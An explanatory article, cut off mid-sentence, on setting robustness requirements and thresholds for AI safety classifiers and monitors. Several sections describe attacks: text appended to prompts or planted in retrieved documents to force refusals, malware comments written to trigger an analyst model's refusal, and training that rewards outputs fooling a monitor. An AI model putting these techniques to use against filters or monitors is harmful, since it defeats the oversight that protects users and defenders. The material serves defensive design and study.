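# Directional robustness for safety classifiers: what to require when attackers push errors one way

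## What is a one-directional robustness requirement?

A safety classifier is a program that sorts material into harmful and harmless. It may read the prompts people send to a language model (an input filter), the model's answers (an output filter), or the running record of what an AI system does (a monitor). Spam filters and virus scanners are the same kind of program, and much of the theory comes from research on them.

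A safety classifier can err by letting a harmful input through or by blocking a harmless one. Attackers disguise harmful messages to get them through, but they usually have no reason to get other people's harmless messages blocked. Under a one-directional robustness requirement, or directional requirement for short, the classifier must therefore still catch harmful inputs after an attacker has altered them, and it must leave ordinary harmless inputs alone. It may flag harmless inputs that someone has tampered with.

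### Scores, thresholds and rare events

Most classifiers give each input a score and flag the input if its score exceeds a threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms. The pair of rates at a given threshold is called an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate, against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. It runs from the corner where the classifier flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything.

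Suppose that 10,000 harmless messages and 10 harmful ones pass through a filter in a day. Three thresholds might give these invented counts:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0 | 500 | 5% | 2.0% |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | 100 | 1% | 8.3% |
| High | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0.1% | 37.5% |

At the middle threshold the filter catches nine harmful messages in ten and flags one harmless message in a hundred, which sounds good. But one per cent of 10,000 is 100, so 100 of its 109 flags are wrong. The share of flags that are right, the precision, depends on how common harmful inputs are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, gives the formula. With $\pi$ for the share of inputs that are harmful, $m$ for the miss rate and $a$ for the false-alarm rate, it reads:

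$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the term with $a$ is much larger than the others. People tend to overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) calculated the effect for a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which belong to real break-ins. Even a detector that never missed would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

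The rarity in these examples is realistic. Cyber Daily, a news site, quoted OpenAI's estimate that 0.05 per cent of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, half the share of harmful messages in the table. A detector for such messages with the middle row's two rates would be right in about 4 per cent of its flags. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* cautions that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can shift the reported numbers considerably. Test sets tend to hide how often flags are wrong, because their builders include far more harmful cases than real traffic contains. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore concludes that a benchmark's F1, a popular score that combines precision with the detection rate, reveals little about how a detector behaves in use.

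Two practical details limit which operating points a defender can choose. If a classifier gives its top score to, say, 3 per cent of harmless inputs, no threshold that flags anything can bring the false-alarm rate below 3 per cent. A monitor that scores a long answer step by step can also err at each step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore counts a false alarm whenever a safe sequence sets off the alarm at any step.

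### The symmetric error and the directional error

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make the classifier get it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, adds that the altered input stays similar to the original, for example under some measure of distance. No classifier can withstand every conceivable alteration, so researchers set an attack budget, which limits how far the attacker may change an input, whether in pixel values or in the number of words changed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this the first step towards any guarantee. The defender states exactly which attacks the model should resist, then trains it against the worst of them.

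The usual yardstick treats both classes alike. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use the standard definition of robust error: the share of inputs for which at least one alteration within the budget leads to a wrong label. Let $s(x)$ be the score of input $x$, let $t$ be the threshold, and let $B(x)$ be the set of all inputs that the attacker can reach from $x$ within the budget, including $x$ itself. For a safety classifier the symmetric error is then

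$$R_{\text{sym}} = \pi\,P\big(\exists x' \in B(x): s(x') \le t \mid \text{harmful}\big) + (1-\pi)\,P\big(\exists x' \in B(x): s(x') > t \mid \text{harmless}\big)$$

The directional error keeps the search for the worst alteration in the harmful term and drops it from the harmless one:

$$R_{\text{dir}} = \pi\,P\big(\exists x' \in B(x): s(x') \le t \mid \text{harmful}\big) + (1-\pi)\,P\big(s(x) > t \mid \text{harmless}\big)$$

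The directional error is never larger than the symmetric error $R_{\text{sym}}$. Their harmful terms are identical, and any harmless input that the classifier flags unaltered also counts as flagged in $R_{\text{sym}}$, because $x$ belongs to $B(x)$. The gap between the two errors consists of harmless inputs that pass unaltered but would be flagged after some alteration within the budget. Zhang and colleagues split robust error into the ordinary error and a "boundary error", the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an alteration within the budget could move across its decision boundary. The directional error includes the boundary error on harmful inputs but not on harmless ones.

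The symmetric and directional counts can differ widely. Suppose that, at the middle threshold, disguises get five of the nine detected messages through, raising misses from one to six, and tampering could push 800 more harmless messages over the threshold. The symmetric count is then 906 errors in 10,010 messages, or about 9 per cent. The directional count leaves out the 800 added false alarms, so it is 106, or about 1 per cent. A team guided by the symmetric count would spend most of its effort on 800 errors that perhaps no one has a motive to cause.

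A toy example from Zhang and colleagues shows how the choice of error measure can change which classifier looks best. Inputs lie on a line divided into strips that alternate between harmful and harmless, each as wide as the attack budget. An accurate classifier labels every unaltered input correctly, but an attacker can push any input across a border, so its symmetric error is 100 per cent. A classifier that flags everything has a symmetric error of only 50 per cent, so it looks better. That advantage disappears under the directional error, where both score 50 per cent, because attackers leave harmless inputs unchanged and the accurate classifier gets all of those right. The example is artificial, and neither classifier would be useful as a filter.

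A limit on total errors is still a poor requirement for a filter. On the day's traffic, a program that flags nothing makes ten errors, while the middle threshold makes 101 with no attacker present, so the program that flags nothing looks ten times better. The directional requirement therefore sets separate limits on the worst-case miss rate within the attack budget and the false-alarm rate on unattacked inputs. Each rate is measured on one class only, so neither depends on how rare harmful inputs are. The false-alarm limit is also easy to apply because, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out, a deployer can set the threshold from harmless traffic alone.

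Google's work on detecting cyber misuse of its Gemini models follows this pattern. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes should raise few false alarms on harmless data, including ordinary user traffic and very long coding contexts, while missing few attack prompts, whether short or long. A fixed collection of attacks can only give a lower bound on the worst-case miss rate, because someone may find a disguise that the collection lacks.

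Unattacked traffic also includes prompts that can look disguised, because harmless users paste in code, write in odd formats and ask for role-play. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a guard model whose training applies disguises to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that the model does not learn to treat a complicated format as a sign of bad intent. This symmetric training can still serve a directional requirement, because the false-alarm limit has to hold on all ordinary traffic, including prompts that look disguised.

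### Which error costs more, and which error an attacker can cause

Two asymmetries are easy to confuse. The first is in how much damage each error does, since a miss may do more than a false alarm, or the reverse. The second is in which errors an adversary can cause, which may be misses, false alarms or both.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which gives a widely used classification of attacks, links the error an attacker wants to the error that harms the defender. It separates attacks that aim at misses, such as a virus author's, from attacks that aim at false alarms, such as a merchant's attempt to get a competitor's customers blocked as intruders. According to the paper, the defender suffers large losses from misses under the first kind of attack and from false alarms under the second. This follows from the assumption that whatever the defender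 loses the attacker gains, which the paper makes for ease of exposition but says its arguments do not need.

In practice the assumption often fails. A spammer wants misses, but for the person who owns the mailbox one lost job offer is worse than a dozen advertisements. Safety classifiers can fall into any of the four combinations:

| | The attacker can cause misses | The attacker can cause false alarms |
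|---|---|---|
| **A miss costs more** | A filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. Attackers reword their requests to look like homework. | A monitor alerts guards to break-ins at a laboratory. An intruder sets it off with harmless events until the guards stop looking. |
| **A false alarm costs more** | A filter removes prank messages from an emergency text line. Pranksters write messages that read like real calls for help. | A filter screens images sent to a hospital's AI assistant. An outsider alters harmless scans so that the filter rejects them. |

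The directional requirement fits the left-hand column, whichever error is worse. In the formulas, the severity of an error is a multiplier on its term, while the direction of attack determines which term includes the search over $B(x)$. A defender who cares ten times more about misses can multiply the term for harmful inputs by ten, whether or not anyone is attacking.

An experiment on spam in *Adversarial classification* (2018) shows the separate effects of the direction of attack and the penalty assigned to each type of error. When an adversary altered the spam, a standard filter became much less accurate, but its false-alarm rate did not change because the adversary never altered legitimate mail. When false alarms were penalized more heavily, the adversary-aware filter proposed in the same paper produced fewer of them and more misses.

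*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies a real case from the right-hand column, attacks that make guard models reject harmless requests. The laboratory case adds a complication, because an attacker there can use false alarms to cause a miss. Axelsson mentions an old piece of security lore that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the working day, when the staff have grown used to false alarms.

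### Where the idea came from

Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion attacks back to 1988, and credit two groups with showing in 2004 that small changes could fool the linear classifiers used in spam filters. One of those groups, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), defined the threat as one-sided. *Adversarial Classification* describes spam filtering as a game in which the adversary may modify malicious messages but not innocent ones. The adversary gains when a malicious message passes, loses when the filter catches it, and neither gains nor loses from innocent mail. The filter's owner weights each type of error separately, so the paper distinguishes how much an error matters to the owner from which errors the adversary tries to cause.

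Dalvi and colleagues used a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word and compares the total with a threshold. For a message that the filter would catch, the adversary measures how far the total is above the threshold, then looks for the cheapest set of word changes that would bring it below. It makes the changes only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. The value of a delivered message therefore limits the attack, and a spammer will not edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. The filter can compute these changes in advance and adjust for them. In tests on spam, this adjusted filter greatly outperformed the ordinary one, though Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's costs, which they admitted was unlikely in practice.

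*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) turned the same setup into a training objective. It adds the loss on unmodified harmless examples to the loss on harmful examples after the attacker rewrites them. This is the directional error with a smoother penalty instead of a count of mistakes. In one version, the attacker makes the smallest change that evades the filter, or sends the original if that change would exceed a fixed limit. Meanwhile, malware researchers had built detectors to withstand an attacker who can only add features to a file.

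Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) stated the requirement in general form in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*. They call the harmful class the "sensitive" class and ask for certificates for that class alone. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a given decision, here the decision to flag. In a plain-language account with the same title, Pfrommer (2023) describes the other half of the goal as high accuracy on all other inputs when nobody has altered them. The account also lists malware, phishing sites, social media bots and fraudulent insurance claims among the settings where the problem arises.

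The threshold matters as much here as it does without an attacker. A classifier that flags everything is certified on every harmful input at any attack budget, but it gets every harmless input wrong. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore describe performance as a surface, their counterpart of the ROC curve, which gives the share of harmful inputs certified at each combination of threshold and attack budget. Computing the whole surface takes too much computation for most older methods, so they compare classifiers at the threshold where accuracy on unaltered inputs is equal for both classes. This makes the comparison fair, but a filter for rare events could seldom use that threshold because it would raise too many false alarms. With 95 per cent accuracy on each class, the filter would raise 500 false alarms on the day's traffic in the first table while catching nine or ten harmful messages.

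## When do attackers really push errors in only one direction?

The directional requirement ignores tampering with harmless inputs, on the assumption that nobody has a reason to tamper with them. This is reasonable when one person is typing into a chatbot, but doubtful when the filter also receives other people's text or when somebody benefits from a refusal.

### The case for a one-sided attacker

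Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) argue for the assumption for language models in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Their method, erase-and-check, certifies only harmful prompts. They write that an attack in the other direction "makes little sense in practice" because a user is unlikely to make a safe prompt look harmful only to have the model reject it. They still measure how many ordinary safe prompts the method flags, so in effect they adopt the directional requirement.

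The argument works because whoever writes the prompt loses if the filter blocks it. Spam is similar, because the spammer gains nothing when a filter blocks other people's mail. In both cases harmless inputs arrive unaltered, so the assumption holds however skilled the attacker is.

Assuming that attackers push errors in only one direction also allows stronger guarantees. Kumar and colleagues got significantly better certificates than randomized smoothing, a general-purpose technique, by using the special features of the safety setting.

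### When someone else wants the request blocked

A denial-of-service attack makes a service unusable for its legitimate users. An outsider can mount one by making a safety filter raise false alarms on their requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, built and measured such attacks. In their main set-up, a user's software wraps each request in a stored template before sending it to the server. The attacker cannot alter the server but can alter the template, either through a software flaw or by tricking the user into adopting a modified one, so that every later request carries the attacker's text. The attacker uses an automated search to find short text that does not look obviously harmful and makes the filter reject as many harmless requests as possible.

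The requests ranged from general questions to programming, mathematics and reading comprehension. The targets included Llama Guard, a family of filters that Meta publishes openly, and two of OpenAI's chatbots, whose refusals come from their own training. With the attacker's text at the end of each request, the results were:

| Target | What the attacker could use | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
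| Llama Guard 3 | The model's parameters | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Only its responses to queries | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Only its responses to queries | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Only its responses to queries | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Text that worked on Llama Guard 3 | 0.7% |

About 30 characters blocked 97 per cent of requests on Llama Guard 3, even when the search could use only English words. Newer versions were no safer. With the text at a random position, the attack blocked 54 per cent of requests on the first Llama Guard, 80 per cent on the second and 84 per cent on the third. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that GPT-4o resists better because it reasons before answering, but GPT-4o normally has no separate reasoning stage, so the cause is still unclear.

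They also tried two defences that other researchers had designed against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful requests past a model's safeguards. Neither defence brought the attack's success rate below 40 per cent. The defences also made the filter much less accurate on unattacked data, where the detection rate fell below 30 per cent and the false-alarm rate rose above 10 per cent.

These experiments assume the attacker already has a good deal of access. Someone who can rewrite files on the victim's computer could disable the software instead, and anyone who inspects the template can remove the added text. Zhang, Xiong and Mao reply that false alarms are a stealthier form of sabotage. Their results show how badly a filter can fail once an outsider can write into the prompt, but give little evidence of how often outsiders have that access.

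Outsiders can often block answers to other people's questions when an assistant looks things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents and pastes the best matches into the prompt beside the user's question. Anyone who can add a document to the collection may therefore be able to insert text into a stranger's prompt. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes planting documents that the system retrieves for chosen questions and that trigger a safety refusal instead of an answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) used "blocker" documents for the same purpose. Some of its examples cause the model to respond that it lacks the information to answer, so a better safety filter would not stop them.

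Attackers can also use images. They usually cannot know what the user will ask about an image, so the method in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* steers the altered input towards unsafe content in general, without tailoring it to a particular prompt. It succeeded 84 per cent of the time across four guard models.

An attacker can also corrupt the classifier. Some defenders quickly retrain a filter after a new attack appears, using a language model to generate many variants of the attack as training examples. *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that a few doctored samples can make the retrained filter flag harmless requests. In one test, it flagged multiple-choice questions, which it had almost never flagged before. The doctored samples drew on one set of exam questions, but the filter flagged questions from a different set at a similar rate, so it had learned to react to the format. Filters can also learn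 such shortcuts without an attacker.

In one case, Anthropic had published a string that made its Claude models refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that anyone who could place the string in a document, a log file or a shared chat could force a refusal. If the software kept the string in the conversation history, every later turn failed as well. Anthropic had patched this by May 2026.

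### Older versions of the two-sided attacker

Researchers in signal processing had studied two-sided attackers some years earlier. In *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018) call an attacker "partially active" if it alters inputs of only one class and "fully active" if it alters both. One of their examples is the fingerprint that a camera leaves in its pictures. An attacker may remove the fingerprint to hide which camera took a picture, or implant another camera's fingerprint to make the picture seem to come from that camera. Network intrusion detectors also face attacks in both directions. Some attackers disguise malicious traffic, while others flood the detector with synthetic traffic to overstimulate it and cause a denial of service.

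Tondi and colleagues give the attacker a separate distortion limit for each class. The same idea connects the two error measures from the previous section. Let $B_1(x)$ be the set of inputs an attacker can reach from a harmful input $x$, and let $B_0(x)$ be the set reachable from a harmless one. These sets replace $B(x)$ in the corresponding terms of the symmetric error. If nobody can alter harmless inputs, $B_0(x)$ contains only $x$ and the formula gives the directional error. If $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the same, it gives the symmetric error. Many real deployments fall between these two cases. For example, an outsider who plants a document can add text to a harmless prompt but cannot rewrite the user's question, so $B_0(x)$ contains more than $x$, but the allowed changes differ in kind from those for $B_1(x)$.

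Outsiders may also reach only some of the traffic. If they can reach a share $q$ of harmless inputs and cause false alarms on those at a rate $a^*$, the overall false-alarm rate is $(1-q)\,a + q\,a^*$. The filter from the earlier example handles 10,000 harmless messages a day with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If outsiders can plant text in 2 per cent of those messages and the filter flags 80 per cent of the altered ones, it raises 98 false alarms on the untouched messages and 160 on the altered ones. That makes 258 in total, whereas a defender who tests only on unattacked traffic would expect 100.

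### When the author wants the flag

Malware authors' use of refusals contradicts Kumar and colleagues' argument more directly, because these attackers want to trigger a safety filter. Security companies now use language models to analyze suspicious files. If a file contains text that triggers the model's safeguards, the model may refuse to continue, and the malicious code further down may go unread.

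ESET, a security company, found such text in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine (Markovic, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, August 2026). A comment in the script asked for help building a nuclear weapon but did not affect how the script ran. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes spyware with a similar header that conventional methods can still detect.

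ESET reported an attempt but did not show that it had worked. The best available figure comes from *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), which examines 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contain text aimed at AI analysis. The most effective techniques moved the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of test runs. That figure is not specific to refusals, since the samples also include plain lies. One malicious script had a comment describing it as only a prime number generator, and at least four other actors copied the comment into their own scripts.

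These cases involve two classifiers. The model's safeguard looks for dangerous requests, while the scanner looks for malicious code. An analyst who asks what a file does is making a harmless request, so the refusal is a false alarm by the safeguard. If the scanner then treats the unfinished analysis as a pass, the false alarm causes the scanner to miss the malicious code. Someone counting only the scanner's errors would see an ordinary one-sided attack, even though the attacker exploited a false alarm.

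A safeguard that recognized weapons requests more accurately would not help, because the comment does contain one. The mistake is treating text in a file as if the analyst had written it. Fetterman therefore recommends that analysis tools treat such text as evidence and never as an instruction, and ESET wants further checks when a tool gives no answer. The choice of fallback matters even when there is no false alarm. In an experiment in *From Shield to Target* (2026), attackers used up a guardrail's computing allowance, and malicious content passed because the system let inputs through by default.

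### When the attacker is a training process

A filter can also face attacks from the model it monitors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, considers training schemes in which a helper model gives feedback to a main model. If the main model's reward depends on the helper's verdict, outputs that fool the helper earn more reward, so training reinforces them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the "adversary" may be just gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to improve its score.

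Suppose that training subtracts a penalty whenever a monitor flags an output. A harmful output that earns reward on the task then gets a higher total reward if the monitor misses it. Making a harmless output look harmful would only bring a penalty, so training does not encourage false alarms. In this respect, training fits the one-sided model better than many human attackers do. However, a spammer stops editing a message when delivery no longer justifies more edits, whereas training keeps optimizing against the monitor for as long as it runs and the reward can still rise.

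A more capable helper might not solve the problem. The essay's main evidence comes from the board game Go, where an adversary beat the superhuman program KataGo in 97 per cent of games after training with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Monitors that developers use only for evaluation face less pressure because their verdicts are not part of the reward. Some pressure remains if developers abandon or adjust training runs when the monitor raises a flag, because this favours models that pass.

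Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that tuning a model to avoid its filter raises both kinds of error. In their view, such tuning often leaves outputs close to the filter's threshold, where its decisions are least reliable. They support this with a simple model of what an output is worth. Suppose that the filter's score $s$ is the true probability that an output is harmful, and that the filter blocks outputs above the threshold $t$. Let $u$ be the value of an output to the user, let 1 be the cost of showing a harmful output, and let $\lambda$ be the cost of blocking a harmless one. The expected value is then

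$$V(s) = \begin{cases} u - s & \text{if } s \le t \text{ (shown)} \\ -\lambda(1-s) & \text{if } s > t \text{ (blocked)} \end{cases}$$

Value falls as $s$ rises among shown outputs, because more of them are harmful, and rises with $s$ among blocked outputs, because fewer of them are harmless. On each side, value is therefore lowest next to the threshold. With $u$ and $\lambda$ both 1 and a threshold of 0.5, a shown output is worth 0.95 at a score of 0.05 and 0.55 at 0.45, while a blocked output is worth −0.45 at 0.55 and −0.05 at 0.95.

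The model does not establish that both errors rise. Misses increase if tuning moves harmful outputs from above the threshold to below it, but false alarms increase only if many harmless outputs end up above the threshold. A generator that fully succeeded in avoiding the filter would cause no false alarms. The experiments do not settle this either, because Ball and Haupt compare their method with untuned models and never with a model tuned to avoid the filter. The model also assumes that the score is the true probability of harm. Training against a filter can make this false by finding harmful outputs with very low scores, which are misses far from the threshold.

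Their proposed remedy, Boundary Guidance, rewards a generator for outputs that the filter scores as clearly safe or clearly unsafe. They tested it on four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Another language model rated the harmfulness of each generator's output after filtering, on a scale from 0 to 3. Average harmfulness fell for all four models, in one case from 0.19 to 0.04, while helpfulness rose significantly for two and did not change significantly for the others. A variant that rewarded more blatant answers to harmful prompts, so that the filter would catch them more easily, increased harmfulness for three of the four models because the filter still missed some of those answers.

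Even if Ball and Haupt are right about false alarms, the directional requirement can accommodate the extra ones, because they would occur on the generator's ordinary outputs, without any tampering. The defender would need to remeasure the false-alarm rate after each round of tuning, because rates measured on the old generator would no longer apply.

### Testing the assumption for a particular filter

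Whether the one-sided assumption holds depends on who controls the input, who is harmed by a flag and what the flag triggers. The input is everything the filter reads, which may include templates, retrieved documents, tool outputs and other people's messages as well as the user's own text. If all of it comes from a person who would be harmed by a flag, the directional requirement is enough. If someone else can add text, or if the author would welcome a refusal, the defender also needs a limit on false alarms under attack. Frichette describes the second case, in which a customer of a shared service could force refusals in their own sessions to escape an automated compliance check.

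The system's automatic response to a flag determines how much an attacker can gain from a false alarm. A single refusal does the user little harm if a second try works. An automatic ban is worse, because an attacker could plant text that makes an innocent user lose their account, and an automatic shutdown lets anyone who can trigger the filter stop the whole system. Human review can reverse mistakes, but Cisco Talos, a security research group, warned in August 2026 that waiting for a person may give an intruder time to finish the attack.

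| Deployment | Who can shape the input | Who is harmed by a flag | What to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot refuses single requests | The user | The user | The directional requirement |
| An assistant reads web pages and refuses if it finds harmful text | The user and the authors of the pages | The user | A further limit on false alarms when pages contain planted text |
| A language model scans files for malware | The malware's author | The defender, if a refusal ends the scan | Further checks after every refusal |
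| A monitor's verdicts feed into a model's training | The model in training | The model, through lower reward | The directional requirement, with fresh tests after each round of tuning |
| A monitor shuts down an AI agent automatically | Anyone whose text the agent reads | The agent's operator | A limit on false alarms under attack, and a second check before shutdown |

Changing what a flag does may be easier than making the filter robust in both directions. An assistant could check each retrieved page separately and discard the ones it flags. A planted page would still trigger a false alarm, but the user would lose one source instead of the whole answer, so the attacker would gain much less.

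## How is the threshold set when one error matters more than the other?

A defender has to choose a threshold even when nobody disguises anything, and can do so in two established ways. The Neyman-Pearson approach caps one error rate and makes the other as small as possible. The cost-sensitive approach assigns a weight to each type of error and minimizes the expected total. Both lead to the same family of filters, but the cost-sensitive approach does not limit how often either error happens.

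### The best filter for a given cap

Suppose that a filter can tell four kinds of message apart, with these invented shares:

| Kind of message | Share of harmful messages | Share of harmless messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for malware | 40% | 0.1% | 400 |
| Questions about evading a security product | 30% | 0.9% | 33 |
| General questions about hacking | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Everything else | 10% | 90% | 0.1 |

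A defender who may flag at most 1 per cent of harmless messages should flag the malware requests and the evasion questions. That uses up the allowance and catches 70 per cent of harmful messages. Letting the evasion questions through would free 0.9 points of the allowance, enough to flag a tenth of the general hacking questions. But that would catch only 2 per cent of harmful messages, while flagging the evasion questions catches 30 per cent. The best plan is to flag the group with the highest ratio of harmful to harmless messages first, then work down until the allowance runs out.

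The Neyman-Pearson lemma extends this plan to any kind of input. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, give a formal statement. Let $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ be the probability densities of input $x$ among harmful and harmless inputs, and let $L(x) = p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ be the likelihood ratio. For a cap $\alpha$ on the false-alarm rate, the filter with the fewest misses flags $x$ with probability

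$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L(x) > k \\ \gamma & \text{if } L(x) = k \\ 0 & \text{if } L(x) < k \end{cases}$$

where $k$ and $\gamma$ make the false-alarm rate exactly $\alpha$. The middle line matters only when many inputs share the same ratio. With a cap of 2 per cent, the example filter would flag one general hacking question in nine, at random.

To prove this, let $\phi'$ be any rival filter whose false-alarm rate $a'$ is at most $\alpha$. The product $(\phi - \phi')(p_1 - k\,p_0)$ is never negative, because $\phi$ is 1 wherever $p_1 - k\,p_0$ is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Summing this product over all inputs shows that the detection rate of $\phi$ exceeds the rival's by at least $k(\alpha - a')$, which cannot be negative.

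Nobody knows the two densities for real messages, so classifiers use a trained score in place of the likelihood ratio. The score only has to rank inputs in the same order as the ratio would. Doubling every score, or squashing them all into a smaller range without changing their order, doesn't change any decision as long as the threshold is adjusted in the same way.

### Putting a price on each error

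Let $c_{\text{FA}}$ be the cost of a false alarm, $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a miss, and $p$ the probability that a given input is harmful. Flagging the input costs $(1-p)\,c_{\text{FA}}$ on average, and passing it costs $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{FA}}}{c_{\text{FA}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derived the general version of this rule. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. An error can also be worse on some inputs than on others, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes, and each input then gets its own threshold. A filter could use a lower threshold for questions about weapons than for insults.

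By Bayes' rule, the cost-sensitive condition is the same as

$$L(x) > \frac{c_{\text{FA}}}{c_{\text{miss}}} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is again the share of inputs that are harmful. This is a threshold on the likelihood ratio, so a cap and a pair of prices each pick a point on the same ROC curve. The difference appears when $\pi$ changes. With a price ratio of 99 and one harmful message in a thousand, the threshold on $L$ is about 10, and the example filter flags the malware requests and evasion questions. If harmful messages become ten times as common, the threshold falls to 1. The filter then also flags general hacking questions, and its false-alarm rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent. That is the right response if the prices are right. But a support team that can handle only 100 complaints a day would be overwhelmed, and a cap on false alarms would have protected it.

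The cost-sensitive rule also needs scores that are accurate probabilities. According to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), a fixed cost threshold does not guarantee error rates when a classifier is overconfident. Safety filters are especially prone to overconfidence because their training data contain a far higher share of harmful examples than real traffic does. Suppose a filter trained on equal numbers of each class gives a message a 90 per cent chance of being harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. In traffic with one harmful message per thousand, the correct odds are 9 to 999, or a chance of 0.9 per cent. Elkan gives a formula for this correction. He recommends training on the data without changing the mix of classes and applying the costs afterwards, because changing the mix has little effect on the standard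 Bayesian and decision-tree methods he examined.

Some teams set neither a cap on one error rate nor relative weights for the two errors. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of guardrail classifiers for language models, sets thresholds by the Youden index, which maximizes the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Maximizing this difference amounts to flagging a message whenever $L(x)$ exceeds 1. If one message in a thousand is harmful, this rule is the best choice only if a miss is as bad as 999 false alarms.

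### Why the observed error rate is not a cap

The obvious way to enforce a 5 per cent cap, setting the threshold so that 5 per cent of a sample of harmless examples exceed it, often fails. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested it on simulated data in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each and set a threshold on each one. The scores of the two classes followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for the class whose errors they wanted to cap and on 2 for the other. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5 per cent. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better.

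The failure occurs because the threshold is estimated from a sample. The correct threshold is the score that exactly 5 per cent of all harmless inputs exceed. The estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high, and whenever it is too low, the filter breaks the cap. More data makes the typical violation smaller but does not make violations less frequent.

No method can rule out exceeding the cap, because a sample can always be unrepresentative by chance. Rigollet and Tong say the best one can hope for is a cap that holds with high probability. The defender therefore needs a second number, $\delta$, for the chance that the procedure produces a filter whose true error rate is above the cap. To keep $\delta$ small, the observed error rate must be below the cap by some margin.

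### The order-statistic algorithm

Tong and colleagues worked out how far below. Their algorithm works with any classifier that produces a score. With the cap on false alarms, it runs as follows:

1. Split the harmless examples at random into two halves.
2. Train the classifier on one half together with all the harmful examples.
3. Score the $n$ harmless examples in the other half and sort the scores from lowest to highest, $T_{(1)} \le \dots \le T_{(n)}$.
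4. For each rank $k$, calculate the largest possible chance that a threshold at $T_{(k)}$ breaks the cap:

$$v(k) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-k} \binom{n}{i}\, \alpha^{i} (1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

5. Take the smallest $k$ for which $v(k) \le \delta$, and flag any new input that scores above $T_{(k)}$.

The formula in step 4 comes from counting how many of the $n$ scores exceed a fixed value. Let $q$ be the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all harmless inputs exceed. A threshold at $T_{(k)}$ is too low only if it lies below $q$, which requires that at most $n-k$ of the $n$ scores exceed $q$. Each score exceeds $q$ with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, so the chance that at most $n-k$ do is a sum of binomial probabilities. This calculation doesn't depend on the classifier or the distribution of its scores, so the same guarantee holds for a bad classifier, although it misses more harmful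 inputs than a good one.

With 1,000 held-out harmless examples and both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the algorithm allows 38 of them to exceed the threshold, compared with 50 under the obvious method. In the simulation with two bell curves, the higher threshold raises the miss rate from about 36 to about 41 per cent.

The strictest threshold the algorithm can choose is the highest score in the sample, $T_{(n)}$. Even this breaks the cap if all $n$ scores happen to fall below $q$, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. The guarantee is therefore available only if

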